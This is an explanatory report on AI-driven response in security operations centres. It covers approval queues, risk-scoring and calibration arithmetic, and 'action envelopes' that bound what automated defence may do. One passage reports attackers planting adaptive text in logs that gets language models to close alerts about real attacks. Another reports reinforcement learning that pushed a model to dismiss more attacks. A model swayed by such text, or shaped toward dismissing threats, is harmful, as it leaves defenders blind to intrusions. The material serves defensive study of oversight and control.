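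The average response time can improve while the servers remain just as exposed. If the SOC automates its response to another 100 trivial alerts, the share of alerts a person reviews falls to 5 per cent and the average falls to 4 minutes, but the response for each server still takes 61 minutes.

In Crowley's 2026 survey, the measure SOCs most often report is the number of incidents handled, which 70 per cent of respondents cited. This count doesn't measure speed, even as an average. Crowley recommends measuring the time from detection to containment, among other things. To reveal the problem with the servers, a SOC would have to report that time separately for the cases that people review.

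### How many alerts there are

Most published figures on alert volume come from surveys that security vendors paid for, and they differ widely. CIO Dive reports that in the Ponemon Institute's survey of 649 practitioners for the AI company Crogl, organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37 per cent. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) adds that seven people were responsible for these alerts. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) gives 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 a year earlier, with 63 per cent left unaddressed. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a survey by Prophet Security in which only about a quarter of organisations received more than 500 alerts a day, 28 per cent of alerts went uninvestigated, and an average investigation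 took 75 minutes.

"Investigate" can't mean the same thing in all these surveys. If Ponemon's seven people all worked an eight-hour day, they would have about two minutes for each of the 1,600 alerts they investigated daily. At Prophet's 75 minutes per alert, they would get through 45 a day. Many of the Ponemon investigations must therefore be quick glances or largely automatic.

The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that reviewing 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. This calculation strongly supports automating triage, but it is less relevant to approval, because most alerts never lead to a proposed action.

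A small change in the share of alerts that require approval can determine whether approval works at all. If 1 per cent of Ponemon's 4,330 daily alerts required it, one reviewer on duty around the clock would receive fewer than two requests an hour and answer in about 14 minutes on average. At 3 per cent the average would rise to about 1 hour 40 minutes, and above roughly 3.3 per cent the reviewer could never catch up.

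Better detection can push a SOC over that limit. SC Media's *New 2026 Agentic SecOps Report* (2026) gives the example of a SOC that once processed 200 alerts a day and made 50 decisions. With AI it processes 2,000 and closes 1,700 automatically, leaving 300 for people. The SOC detects attacks sooner, but its people have six times as many decisions to make. If each reviewer handles six an hour, the SOC would need at least three on duty at all times instead of one.

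### Nights and weekends

Few SOCs have many people on duty at night. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, 79 per cent of SOCs operated around the clock, but the most common team size was two to ten people (Crowley, 2025). Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A team of ten can therefore keep at most two people on duty at all times, and they may not both have the authority to isolate a critical server.

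Some SOCs rely on an outside company to watch for alerts out of hours and pass serious ones to internal staff. Such a SOC counts as open at two in the morning, but the person watching may still have to wake someone for permission. This may help explain the much bleaker result in *Most organisations lack mature 24x7 security operations* (Lagonsin, 2026), which reports that 64 per cent of organisations in a Logicalis survey of 357 professionals lacked mature round-the-clock security operations. Logicalis sells managed security services, and maturity is a higher standard than being open.

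Security operations centres (SOCs) have the fewest staff at weekends and holidays. In Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), 78 per cent of respondents with a SOC cut its staffing by at least half at these times, and 6 per cent left it empty. The most common reason was employees' work-life balance. Of the respondents who reported a ransomware attack, 52 per cent said it came on a weekend or holiday, which together make up less than a third of the year.

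In the queue model, if a SOC goes from two reviewers to one while requests continue at five an hour, the mean time to an answer rises from 12 minutes to 60. Fewer requests at weekends would reduce the delay, since employees do less that could set off a false alarm, but an attacker can easily trigger enough requests to offset the drop.

Sophos found that criminals launch 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours. That is not much higher than the 76 per cent expected if attacks were spread evenly over a week with 40 business hours. Even if attackers did not time their attacks deliberately, most requests to stop ransomware would arrive when the fewest people are available to approve them.

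### When approval fails

Approval can work when the damage window is much longer than the time it takes to get an answer. In the queue model, one request in twenty takes more than three times the mean, so a SOC that answers in 20 minutes on average needs a window of about an hour to answer 19 out of 20 requests in time.

The usual rule is to require a person's approval when a mistaken response would be expensive, as with a server that customers depend on, regardless of how quickly an attack could do damage. But such a server is often the one an attacker most wants to reach, and its data may be gone within minutes. Case-by-case approval fails when the cases sent to people are the ones that leave the least time to prevent damage.

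## What happens when a model acts alone

If a SOC can't wait for human approval, it can let software contain an attack automatically. A fixed rule may be enough, such as one that isolates any laptop that starts renaming files in bulk. But that rule also isolates machines during approved migrations, so some newer systems add an AI model to weigh the evidence in each case. This makes the response fast at any hour, but the model's mistakes take effect before a person has seen them.

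### From signals to a decision

Microsoft says its Defender security software automatically contains an attack by combining signals from many sources into one incident, identifying which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then isolating or disabling them.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gives the arithmetic for a design of this kind. Every machine and account has a risk score r between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight w raises the score to

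1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Suppose the leaking file server starts with a risk score of zero. An unusually large transfer with weight 0.6 raises the score to 0.6, and a destination the server has never contacted, with weight 0.5, raises it to 0.8. Canale's software raises an alert at 0.7 if at least two signals agree. Signals from rules that fire often count for less. A signal of strength 0.9 has a weight of 0.6 if its rule fires five times a day, but only 0.09 if it fires 90 times. The score also halves every six hours.

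A language model then reads the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background facts such as who owns the machine and whether that person is on call. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1. In Canale's containment test, a "malicious" label with a confidence of at least 0.8 isolates the machine or account at once. A "benign" label closes the alert, and everything else goes to a person.

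### When acting is cheaper than asking

The first section's threshold for isolating the file server came from comparing isolation with doing nothing, but here the software can also ask a person. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, C the harm done by wrongful containment, and D the extra damage an attack does while the software waits for a person. Assume the person, once available, always decides correctly.

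| | Real attack | Harmless activity |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | C |
| Wait for a person | D | 0 |

Acting costs (1 − p)C on average and waiting costs pD. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (C + D)

If mistakenly isolating a laptop would cost its owner $2,000 in lost work, and a real attack would do $50,000 of extra damage before a person responded, the break-even probability of an attack is 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4 per cent. For a production database with the same $50,000 at stake, but where a mistaken shutdown costs $200,000, it is 80 per cent. The software should therefore isolate the laptop on fairly weak suspicion but leave the database connected until the evidence is strong.

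A longer review queue lowers the threshold. If the wait triples and the damage rises with it to $150,000, the database's threshold falls from 80 to 57 per cent. Reviewers who sometimes dismiss real attacks also lower it, because waiting for them is then worth less than it is in the formula.

Closing an alert needs its own threshold. Suppose a review takes $20 of an analyst's time and an ignored attack on the laptop would cost at least $50,000. Closing the alert unread then saves money only if the probability of attack is below 0.04 per cent. The software should therefore isolate this laptop if the probability is above about 4 per cent, close the alert if it is below 0.04 per cent, and ask a person in between. A model that is good enough to isolate laptops may still be far too unreliable to dismiss alerts about them.

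### Why the confidence has to be accurate

These thresholds work only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the alerts it rates at 0.9 are attacks. Suppose the software isolates ten databases at a stated confidence of 0.9. If nine of the alerts are real, it prevents $450,000 of damage and causes $200,000 of disruption. If only seven are real, it prevents $350,000 and causes $600,000. The stated confidence is above the 80 per cent threshold in both cases, but in the second the company would have done better to wait. The same error would hardly matter for the laptop, because 70 per cent is still far above its 4 per cent threshold.

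Canale measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, scored 0.25. The larger Gemini 4 did better, at 0.18, but its probabilities are still a poor basis for an 80 per cent threshold.

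Small models that Canale trained for the task gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, because every training example used that number. Any confidence threshold would therefore accept all their verdicts, as at 0.8, or none, as at 0.95. Canale suggests calculating confidence separately from the model's written answer and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training, but did not test this.

### Automatic containment against human review

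Canale's tests use a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 laptops and other devices, 166 production machines and 35 log sources, which record about 415,000 events a day. Canale hid 26 types of attack among these events, along with harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

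The containment test used 73 attacks over a day and a half. The detection software raised alerts for 39 of them, which limited what any response could achieve.

| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts at 0.8 confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 wrongful |

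The reviewers were simulated too, with delays drawn from a distribution based on working hours.

Automation saved a great deal of labour. Seventy-six reviews a day is just over three an hour. In the earlier queue model, one reviewer could answer each in about 21 minutes on average. But staffing that desk around the clock takes four or more employees, which is a lot for a company of 200.

The gain in speed is harder to judge because the two medians cover different sets of attacks. The human median covers 32 attacks and the automatic one covers 17, and both leave out attacks that nobody contained. Half of the human responses, about 16, came within 28.7 minutes, while automatic containment stopped only 17 attacks in total. If every attack had the file server's 30-minute damage window, automation could have stopped at most one more in time than human review did. Automation would probably have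 done better than the reviewers with a 10-minute window, and much worse with a window of several hours.

Canale also tried a stricter confidence threshold of 0.95, which cut automatic actions from 16 to 14 a day and wrongful ones from 2 to 1.3. If every action not counted as wrongful hit a real attack, about 65 per cent of the removed actions were correct. By the break-even formula, that is enough for the software to act alone on the laptop, where the minimum is 4 per cent, but too low for the database, where it should ask a person. The two machines therefore need different thresholds.

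The share of wrongful actions would also be much higher in a real company, where attacks are rarer than the 49 or so a day in the simulation. If attacks were a hundred times rarer but harmless work looked suspicious just as often, the software would take about 0.14 correct actions and 2 wrongful ones a day, so only about 7 per cent of its actions would be against real attacks. Isolating laptops would still be worthwhile, but isolating databases would do far more harm than good.

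### Attacks that the model dismissed

Automation contained fewer attacks mainly because the model closed alerts about real ones. In a separate measurement on the same 73 attacks, Canale showed the models every alert. Flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44 per cent), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31 per cent). Both models also cut false alarms by about 90 per cent, from 33 a day to about 3, so a SOC that tracked only false alarms would have judged either one a success.

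The models cited real evidence but drew the wrong conclusions from it. Neither cited an event missing from the alert, and most of the events they cited in real attacks were part of the attack. Giving Gemini 4 tools to look up further events reduced the number of attacks it missed from 12 to 9, but nearly tripled the number of false alarms that reached analysts.

Training can make a model more likely to dismiss attacks. Canale took a small open model already trained on labelled alerts and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which gives the model points for its decisions. Closing a false alarm scored 1 point, closing an attack −1, sending an attack to review 0.5, and sending a false alarm to review 0. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, closing scores 1 − 2p on average and review scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40 per cent. In the laptop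 example the limit was 0.04 per cent, a thousand times lower.

Before the reinforcement learning, this model closed 36 per cent of alerts about attack types absent from its training. Afterwards it closed between 43 and 86 per cent, depending on the run. Replacing the reinforcement learning with a second round of training on labelled alerts cut the figure to 13 per cent. The points system may explain the difference, but Canale could not confirm it. A penalty five times larger for closing an attack helped in one run but not in another. In one run where the training included every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27 to 16 per cent.

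Attackers can also try to influence the verdict through text they control in the logs. In Canale's tests, fixed instructions to the model almost never worked, but an attacker that adapted its text after each verdict did better. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any manipulation, and the attacker got it to close 56 per cent of the rest within eight tries. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without manipulation and 17 per cent of the rest within four tries. Most attempts backfired and made the models call the activity malicious. The attacks Flash-lite closed without manipulation are at least as worrying, because an attacker needs no skill to benefit from those mistakes.

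### Fixed rules that limit the model

Canale's recommended design takes most decisions away from the model. Rare and severe signals, along with any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, go straight to an analyst. The model receives only the remaining alerts and can close one only if it classifies it as "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. These rules are in effect a small action envelope for closing alerts.

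Canale first ran this design with Gemini 4 on three simulated two-day periods, then on three new ones generated after the design was final.

| | First three periods | Three new periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Attacks detected | 127 | 128 |
| Detected attacks that depended on the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
| Attacks lost through the model's verdict | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms reaching analysts per day | 5.8 | 5.8 |
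| Detection rate, attack types used to tune the rules | 88% | 84% |
| Detection rate, other attack types | 17% | 19% |

The perfect record in the first three periods was partly luck. A model that wrongly dismisses one attack in ten would still make no such mistake in 25 attacks about 7 per cent of the time. In the new periods, Gemini 4 wrongly dismissed 4 of the 23 attacks left to it, or about one in six. Those 4 were only 3 per cent of all attacks detected, because the rules did not let it decide on most of them.

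The rules also helped against manipulation. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks that depended on the model and failed with all seven. It got Gemini 4 to close an alert twice, but both times another alert about the same attack stayed open.

Better detection mattered more than the limits on the model. In one period, Gemini 4 preserved 37 per cent of all attacks when the software scored each machine or account separately, and 67 per cent when it used better-tuned rules and passed risk between linked machines and accounts. Detection depended heavily on which types of attack the software was tuned for. More than four in five attacks of types missing from the tuning never raised an alert, so no rule about closing alerts could have preserved them.

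Canale's systems did worse on real data. On login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included a staged intrusion, they found the intruders only once while staying within 100 false alarms a day. They had only one type of log, which left them little to correlate.

With the recommended design, alerts also queue for analysts again. The design only closes alerts and does not isolate anything, and Canale did not repeat the containment test with it. In the first three periods, about 124 alerts a day still reached analysts, or roughly five an hour. The single reviewer in the earlier queue model would take about 70 minutes to answer each one. A real company would have fewer attacks and so fewer alerts, but every alert that the rules stop the model from closing would still have to wait for a person.

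### Cleaning up and patching

After containment, someone still has to remove the intruder and repair the flaw. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan that work. The researchers attacked ten cloud servers and gave 23 models a copy of each server's disk, along with the alerts and scan results from its security software. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the attackers' actions had raised no alert, so a model had to search the disk to find them.

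Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and none produced a complete result for any server. Claude Opus 4.7 scored best overall, with 79 per cent for detection and 66 per cent for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 71 and 36 per cent. A typical plan stopped a malicious program but did not replace the stolen passwords, block the attacker's connection or check that the customer's service still worked. If software carried out such a plan and then reconnected the server, the attacker could log in again.

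Other models graded the plans, and nobody carried them out, so the scores don't show how often a plan would have caused an outage. The test dates from July 2026, and newer models may do better. Opus 4.7 also refused to work on one of the ten servers, much as hosted models had refused to help Hugging Face's investigators. An automatic response that depends on a single model can therefore fail if that model refuses and nobody is there to switch to another.

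Machines have a better record at repairing flaws before an attack. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched real software for planted flaws and wrote patches without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68 per cent of the total. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams found another 83 vulnerabilities in real software in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026.

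The systems varied widely around the average. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that, for most teams, more than three-quarters of patches were correct, but for two teams only 32 and 23 per cent were. A system that was wrong half the time on a task lost only 6 per cent of its points for that task, but one team still missed second place because of accuracy penalties.

Patching also suits automation better than containment does. The system can rerun the input that triggered the flaw to check that it no longer works, then run the program's other tests. If a patch fails, the system can try again, but a server isolated by mistake is already offline. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked patches by hand after the contest because a patch can pass the tests without properly fixing the flaw. Still, a SOC has no comparable way to check within minutes whether a transfer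 was theft.

The systems' scores differed mostly because some ran more reliably than others over the 143 hours of the final. Zhang and colleagues report that one system stopped working after its central scheduler ran out of memory, and two others stalled partway through, probably because one very large project filled their disks. A SOC that relies on unattended software at night needs an alarm that goes off when that software fails, because it could otherwise mistake a crash for a quiet night.

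### Automatic isolation in real companies

Microsoft publishes its own figures for how quickly Defender contains attacks. In one case at QNET, a direct-selling company, Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first detection, with no analyst involved. Two detectors reacted to a suspicious command in the same second. The software then took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose a response, and 26 seconds to carry it out.

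The 128 seconds is well under the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but longer than the 27-second record. It also excludes the time before detection. Microsoft's timeline appears to show the user opening the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first detection came at 09:23. Microsoft chose to publicise this single success, so it can't be used to estimate how often Defender acts too late or not at all.

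Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device only at a threshold it maintains at 99 per cent precision. It says elsewhere that its automatic response acts only above 99.99 per cent confidence and stops ransomware in three minutes on average. Taken as error rates, these figures would allow one wrongful action in 100 and fewer than one in 10,000 respectively. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a post on the small independent blog trackr.live, argues that the 99 per cent is a confidence threshold for the detectors, not a measured rate of mistakes in customers' networks. That seems a fair reading, and it means that customers still have to measure their own error rate.

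Precision also leaves out missed attacks. Software that isolated one obvious intruder and ignored 99 others would have a precision of 100 per cent.

Judging by the break-even formula, such a high threshold seems too cautious for many of the devices it covers. Requiring 99 per cent makes sense only if a wrongful isolation does 99 times as much damage as waiting. Yet Defender's automatic isolation applies to workstations, ends after a set time and can be lifted by hand, so mistakes are less harmful. For a workstation like the laptop above, the software would leave every case between 4 and 99 per cent to people. Microsoft probably has a commercial reason for this, because customers notice when a product disconnects a working computer and may switch the feature off, while a missed attack is easier to blame on something else.

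### Counting the mistakes

Wrongful containment is usually discovered when someone loses access and complains, although a complaint to the IT help desk may never be counted in the SOC's statistics. When a model closes an alert about a real attack, there is no such complaint, and the SOC's figures improve because the alert has left the queue.

A SOC can look for these errors by having people reread a random sample of closed alerts. In Canale's test, about four in ten of the alerts that flash-lite closed concerned real attacks, so a sample of ten would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Attacks are much rarer in normal operation. If one closed alert in a thousand concerns a real attack, analysts would have to reread about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours.

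Testing with staged attacks takes less work, because the SOC knows in advance what the software should catch. Canale proposes replaying simulated attacks every night and comparing the results with earlier ones. The set has to include attack types that nobody used to tune the system, or the SOC will miss the drop from 88 to 17 per cent. Without such checks, a SOC knows how fast its software responds but not how many attacks the software dismisses. Automatic containment fails when faster responses lead to missed attacks or wrongful actions that nobody counts.

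## Deciding in advance which actions the machine may take

The central argument for hybrid control is that people can keep authority over fast responses by deciding on them in advance. Before any attack, an accountable person sets an action envelope, which defines what the software may do and in which cases. The software then acts at once in any case within the envelope.

For the leaking file server, this removes the 34-minute wait for the second-tier analyst and the 6 minutes the analyst took to decide. If software also does the triage in 1 minute, the server goes offline after 9 minutes (5 for detection, 1 for triage and 3 for execution). By then, 30 per cent of the database has leaked.

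The person deciding also has more time to think. The analyst had 6 minutes in the middle of the night, but a manager writing the permission in advance can spend a week on it, ask the server's users how an outage would affect them, and rehearse an outage. The manager can't know about events such as October's migration, though, so the limits have to exclude the cases where such events would matter most.

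### The parts of an action envelope

An action envelope for isolating laptops might look like this, with invented values:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Disconnect a laptop from everything except the security team's own tools |
| Excluded targets | Laptops of on-call staff, and any machine in a planned migration |
| Required evidence | Two independent detectors agree, and the schedule of planned changes is up to date |
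| Limit on number | Five laptops a day |
| Limit on duration | Four hours for each laptop |
| Escalation rule | Page the on-call analyst at the sixth laptop, or if the schedule is missing |
| Named owner | The head of IT operations |
| Expiry date | 31 March, or earlier if the model changes |

The software can take only the actions on the permitted list. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the principle as "No grant, no effect" and adds that even a well-aligned model needs authorisation.

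Separate lists of actions and machines would be too crude. A company might let software isolate laptops and slow down traffic from a payment server, but not isolate the payment server. Two separate lists would allow that as well. Kang and colleagues borrow a solution from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under stated conditions. They define the envelope as a set of permitted combinations:

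envelope ⊆ A × T × D × P

A stands for types of machine and account, T for periods of time, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for responses. Four types, three periods, three levels and five responses give 180 combinations, and the owner chooses which to allow. In Kang and colleagues' example, software may isolate test machines by itself, but actions against customer-facing services need two approvals. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the software may only make recommendations, which would have prevented the wrongful isolation during the migration.

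A list of excluded targets protects only what someone remembered to put on it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that tests each containment action on a simulated copy of the network before taking it. The test can show, for example, that the action would cut off the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find one another. The system may take only reversible actions when it acts alone.

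The required evidence should reflect the costs in the break-even formula but be stated in terms that software can check. After the migration mistake, Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment.

Limiting how many computers the system can isolate each day reduces the damage from a single error. Suppose a faulty update makes the detectors flag all 300 of a company's laptops, and each wrongful isolation costs $2,000. A limit of five a day reduces the first day's cost from $600,000 to $10,000. But if a worm really has infected all 300 laptops, the same limit leaves 295 of them connected until someone raises it. When the system reaches the limit, it must therefore quickly alert someone who can raise it.

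Researchers have tried such limits in simulations. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) sets separate budgets for restoring machines, responding without clear evidence and changing the firewall. The budget for restoring machines is 50 per simulated episode, which was chosen to stress the system, not as a standard for real SOCs. In the controlled benchmark of *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), constraints and budgets improved safety more than the other measures. Approval requirements gave extra protection for high-risk operations but made the software complete fewer tasks. The approvals were simulated, so the benchmark doesn't show how well real people would judge the requests.

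Yazdinejad and colleagues write the escalation rule as a formula. The software must hand over if

t > T or confidence < τC or risk > τR or externality > τX

Here t is the time the software has been acting alone, externality is the effect on other organisations, and T and the three τs are limits set in advance. Any one condition is enough to escalate a case to a person, so adding conditions means more cases escalate. If each of the four held in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the others, about 34 per cent of cases would escalate, so a cautious rule can recreate the approval queue.

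After escalation, the software either requests authorisation or continues with reduced powers. A mild action can protect a lot of data before an analyst responds. Suppose the envelope allows the software to slow the suspicious transfer to a tenth of its speed but not to isolate the file server. If the software slows the transfer after 5 minutes and an analyst isolates the server after 60, only 35 per cent of the database leaks.

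### Ghanem's levels, roles and criteria

Ghanem proposes a rule for deciding which actions a machine may take alone. It uses five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What happens | Who is responsible for human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person acts, perhaps using information from the machine | Operator |
| 1 | The machine proposes an action, and a person decides and carries it out | Operator |
| 2 | The machine carries out an action after a person approves it | Operator, with a supervisor deciding what needs approval |
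| 3 | The machine acts within an envelope, and a person can stop it | Supervisor, within an envelope set by the accountable owner |
| 4 | The machine acts, and people learn of it afterwards, if at all | Accountable owner |

Level 2 is stricter than in Mohsin and colleagues' scale, where only critical actions wait for approval.

The operator performs or approves individual actions. The supervisor watches the machine work within its envelope, stops it when necessary and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. The accountable owner decides which kinds of action may reach Levels 3 and 4, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. Ghanem wants the owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. This may be difficult in a small SOC, so the owner will often have to come from elsewhere in the organisation.

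Five criteria determine the highest level an action may have:

- **Consequence** is how much harm a mistaken action would do.
- **Reversibility** is whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for review.
- **Verifiability** is whether something independent of the model can check its judgement. A fixed rule or a separate sensor is better for this than a similar model, which may make the same mistakes.
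- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the defence system itself.

Level 4 requires high reversibility, low consequence, high verifiability and low adversarial exposure. An action can reach Level 3 if it misses only one of those conditions, or if it is too urgent for human review and is either highly reversible or highly verifiable. Level 2 is for actions with high consequence or low reversibility, if there is time for an informed review. Level 1 is for actions with low verifiability and either high consequence or high adversarial exposure. People always make some decisions, including whether to change an envelope, replace a model or switch off a security control.

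### Applying the rule to four actions

The ratings below are illustrative. They assume that a fixed rule confirms the case for blocking the address and that two independent detectors agree about the laptop. They also assume that a second administrator can restore the disabled account and that the plant's operators have an hour to decide about the controller, a computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves.

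| Action | Consequence | Reversibility | Urgency | Verifiability | Adversarial exposure | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address for one hour | Low | High | High | High | High | 3 |
| Isolate a laptop | Low | High | High | High | High | 3 |
| Disable an administrator's account | High | High | High | Low | High | 3 or 1 |
| Shut down an industrial controller | High | Low | Low | Low | High | 2 or 1 |

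The first two actions are easy to place. Ghanem also puts temporary blocking at Level 3, and allows Level 3 for isolating a live server if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. A laptop is usually less important than a live server, so Level 3 seems reasonable for isolating a laptop if reconnection works.

Locking the administrator's account meets the conditions for two levels. It qualifies for Level 3 because an intruder using the account could do serious damage within minutes, and restoring access takes little time. But it also matches Level 1, because no independent evidence confirms that the account was stolen, and losing an administrator during an attack could be harmful. The rule doesn't say which level takes priority. If the highest level applies, the machine can lock out administrators on its own judgement, but if Level 1 acts as a cap, a stolen account stays active until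 someone responds.

A narrower action may avoid the choice. For suspicious logins, Kang and colleagues suggest measures such as an extra identity check or a block on one source, which slow an intruder without necessarily locking out the real administrator. The owner also has to check that someone else can restore the account, because disabling the only account with that power is much harder to undo.

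Shutting down the controller qualifies for Levels 1 and 2, which both leave the decision to a person. But suppose an independent pressure sensor confirms that a tank will burst in ten seconds, too soon to consult anyone. The action is now urgent and highly verifiable, so the rule allows Level 3 even if a sudden shutdown would ruin equipment. Yet Ghanem defines Level 3 as covering reversible actions with bounded consequences, so the definition conflicts with the rule. Ghanem acknowledges that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often can't be undone.

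The accountable owner also decides what counts as "high" and "low", so two companies can apply the same rule to the same action and reach different levels. Ghanem considers this useful for adoption but a weakness for comparing organisations. Supervisors may tune envelopes within policy, but changing an envelope is a governance decision, so an organisation also has to decide whether raising the daily limit from five laptops to ten is tuning or a change.

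### Two practical versions

In the summary of the Security Autonomy Matrix published by SANS, reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting each get their own level of autonomy. An agent that removes fraudulent emails might read mailboxes on its own but need approval for each deletion. The level depends on how much damage a mistake could do and whether people can reverse it before the damage spreads.

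An agent gains more autonomy through a good record and can lose it again. In one sample row of the matrix, an analyst first approves every isolation. After three months of accurate isolations, the agent may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, but a person must still approve isolating servers. Two false isolations in a quarter would revoke that permission.

Three months may provide too little evidence. If an agent proposes only ten isolations in that time and is wrong once in ten on average, it has a 35 per cent chance of a perfect record. At that error rate, the chance of a perfect record falls below 5 per cent only after 29 isolations. A small company may do better to require a minimum number of cases instead of a fixed period.

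Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, take another approach in a prototype for schools and universities. Fixed rules, not the language model, determine how serious an alert is and which response to propose. The procedure then depends on the risk:

- For high risk, the software can act immediately if the policy and safety checks allow it. The model analyses the incident afterwards.
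- For medium risk, the model prepares an explanation, and an administrator approves or rejects the response.
- For low risk, the software watches the address and may escalate if the activity continues.

Many people at a university often share one internet address, so blocking it can cut off legitimate users. The software checks a list of protected addresses when it first handles an alert and again just before acting, in case someone has added the address in the meantime. Blocks also have time limits.

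In laboratory tests with simulated alerts, the rules gave the expected result in all 30 cases designed to test their boundaries. This shows that the software followed its rules, but not that the rules were good. The tests did not measure how often the software would disrupt legitimate users.

The language model contributed little in tests on ten invented cases. Fixed rules and stored reference notes alone passed every automatic quality check in all 30 runs. With the model added, only 18 runs passed every check, and another program had to correct the model's output each time. The model also added about 38 seconds per analysis. It was very small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the rules already covered the types of alert tested, so a stronger model might help more with unfamiliar attacks. But for known cases, an envelope can work without a language model making any decisions.

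The model can delay approval even when it only gives advice. When eight medium-risk alerts arrived together on a computer that could run only one model request at a time, processing them all took about five minutes. High-risk alerts avoid this delay because the model analyzes them after the response.

The matrix sorts actions mainly by how much harm a mistake would do, while Huynh and colleagues sort alerts mainly by how serious the attack appears. The break-even formula needs both factors. Suppose a high-risk alert concerns the shared address of a new student residence that nobody has added to the protected list. Huynh and colleagues' software could cut off the whole building. Under the matrix, the owner would have to consider that damage beforehand, but the rules might also require a person's approval during an attack that leaves no time for it. A sound envelope would combine the matrix's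 limits on actions with separate rules for urgent alerts.

### A limit in an electricity grid

An envelope can forbid an action no matter how confident the software is, as in Yazdinejad and colleagues' smart-grid scenario. A defence system monitoring a substation's network detects apparently malicious commands aimed at the protection relays, which disconnect a power line when they detect a dangerous fault. The system is highly confident that it has found an attack.

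The machine may isolate parts of the computer network, reroute control traffic and block suspicious outside addresses within milliseconds, but it needs human authorisation to change the relays' protection logic or operate physical switches. A wrong network block could disrupt communication until someone removes it, but a wrong relay setting could leave a power line unprotected during a fault. The authorisation requirement applies at any confidence score, because even certainty that an attack is under way wouldn't remove that risk.

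The limit also means the defence system can't fully respond to some attacks on its own. If an intruder has already changed a relay's settings, isolating the network can block further commands, but an engineer has to restore the old settings. If stopping a cascade of failures required opening circuit breakers, the system would have to wait for authorisation. Relays already open breakers automatically for ordinary electrical faults, but they follow fixed logic that engineers can test in advance. Engineers can't get the same assurance from a model that interprets possible cyberattacks.

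Even a permitted network action, such as isolating a substation's network, may disrupt neighbouring operators. Yazdinejad and colleagues want the software to escalate actions that affect outside organisations. The researchers also include deception, such as decoy systems, among the actions an envelope might permit, but list its use as a reason to escalate. An operator would have to resolve that conflict before software could follow the rules. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how to draw the boundary but not how well it would hold in an attack.

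### Is advance permission real control?

Critics can object that advance permission gives people control in name only, because nobody can foresee every case and the machine still chooses among the permitted actions. Yazdinejad and colleagues treat that choice as the difference between agentic defence and ordinary automation. An agent selects the response itself, whereas a fixed script carries out a response that a person selected.

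A model can choose the wrong action even when it stays within its limits. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) gave a model a short list of permitted responses. When alerts showed someone misusing a valid account, the model four times proposed blocking an address and never proposed disabling the account.

Better planning may not solve the problem. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that crises in critical infrastructure bring surprises that go beyond earlier assumptions. Their paper includes a "human-in-command" arrangement, in which people set goals, limits and escalation thresholds and AI works within them. But limits written before a crisis also depend on earlier assumptions.

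The best reply is that the owner needs to foresee only the worst result the envelope allows, not every case. Under the example envelope, software can isolate at most five laptops a day for four hours each. The worst direct result is 20 lost laptop-hours a day, whether the cause is a faulty update, an unusual migration or something nobody has imagined. If the owner understands and accepts that loss, granting the permission is a real decision.

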